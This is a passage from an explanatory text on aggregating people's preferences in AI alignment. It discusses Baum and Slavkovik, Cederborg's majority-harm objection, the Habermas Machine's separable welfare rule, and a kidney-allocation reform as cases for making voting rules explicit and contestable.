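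### Choosing a rule is a moral choice

Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that developers can't avoid ethics by handing moral questions to a vote. Someone still has to decide who has a say, how to measure people's views and how to combine them, and each decision favours some people over others. Their argument builds on earlier work by another researcher, Seth Baum.

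They also distinguish combining people's judgements from weighing the considerations within a single case. Their example is a content moderator deciding whether to remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child who is now an adult and is also an important record of war. Users could vote on whether to remove it, but they would still have to weigh her dignity against the historical record. In Baum and Slavkovik's view, the vote only moves this moral weighing elsewhere, often where it is harder to see.

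Voting on the rule doesn't solve the problem. In the transit example, the 55 commuters would choose majority voting, because it gives them lower fares, and the 45 night workers would choose the Borda count, because it gives them the bus. With only those two rules on the ballot, majority voting wins under either rule, so the night workers lose the bus when the rule is chosen.

The objection is sound, but it applies at least as strongly to a hidden rule. Writing the rule down doesn't make the choice neutral, but it lets the night workers see what to object to.

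A more troubling objection is that a group can use an explicit rule to do harm. Thomas Cederborg, who writes about what AI systems should aim for, argues that some rules for groups would let a majority harm a minority. This can happen even under a rule that sounds protective. Suppose the city accepts only deals that leave everyone better off than if talks fail, and a randomly drawn resident decides everything if talks fail. Suppose also that 98 per cent of residents would use that power to close the accessible stations, and that each wheelchair user would lose 100 units as a result. Wheelchair users can then expect to lose 98 units each if talks fail, so a deal in which they each lose 90 counts as an improvement, and the other residents have gained bargaining power merely by being willing to do harm.

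A city could protect people by adding a norm that no vote can override, such as the one against removing a service from people who have no other way to travel. Somebody would have to decide which interests to protect, and if the list were long enough, almost anyone could block almost anything. But the list could be kept short, and people whose interests weren't on it could see that they had been left out.

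### Inspecting, contesting and changing a rule

Because a stated rule is separate from the judges' answers, people can test it before the city uses it. They could run it on the five groups who each reject a plan for a different reason, or on the hundred transit judges, and see which plan wins. If the rule is hidden, someone first has to work it out from the training set-up.

A separate rule is also easier to replace. Bakker and colleagues could switch welfare functions after training because their system used the function only to choose among finished statements. Tessler and colleagues (2026) call this part of the Habermas Machine "a transparent lever" and note that operators could use it to amplify minority voices. A developer who pooled all the comparisons into one reward model might have to collect new answers and train again.

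The rest of the system needs inspection too. The Habermas Machine has no special mechanism for making its candidate statements diverse, and its reward model may wrongly predict the preferences of people who write in non-standard English. If those predictions are wrong, the result can be unfair even when the voting rule is fair. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants the machine's predictions about them so they can correct mistakes. For example, a wheelchair user who saw a prediction that she would rank a plan without lifts first could correct it before the count.

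Their paper opens with a case in which people changed a stated rule. In the early 2000s, the American system for allocating kidney transplants took account of waiting time and how many extra years a recipient could expect to live. Critics asked whether it discriminated against older people and ignored differences in medical urgency. After many rounds of public consultation, it was replaced by a formula that weighed ten variables, and doctors and patient groups widely praised the new version. Patients could make these arguments because they knew what the old formula counted, though the change still took 20 years.
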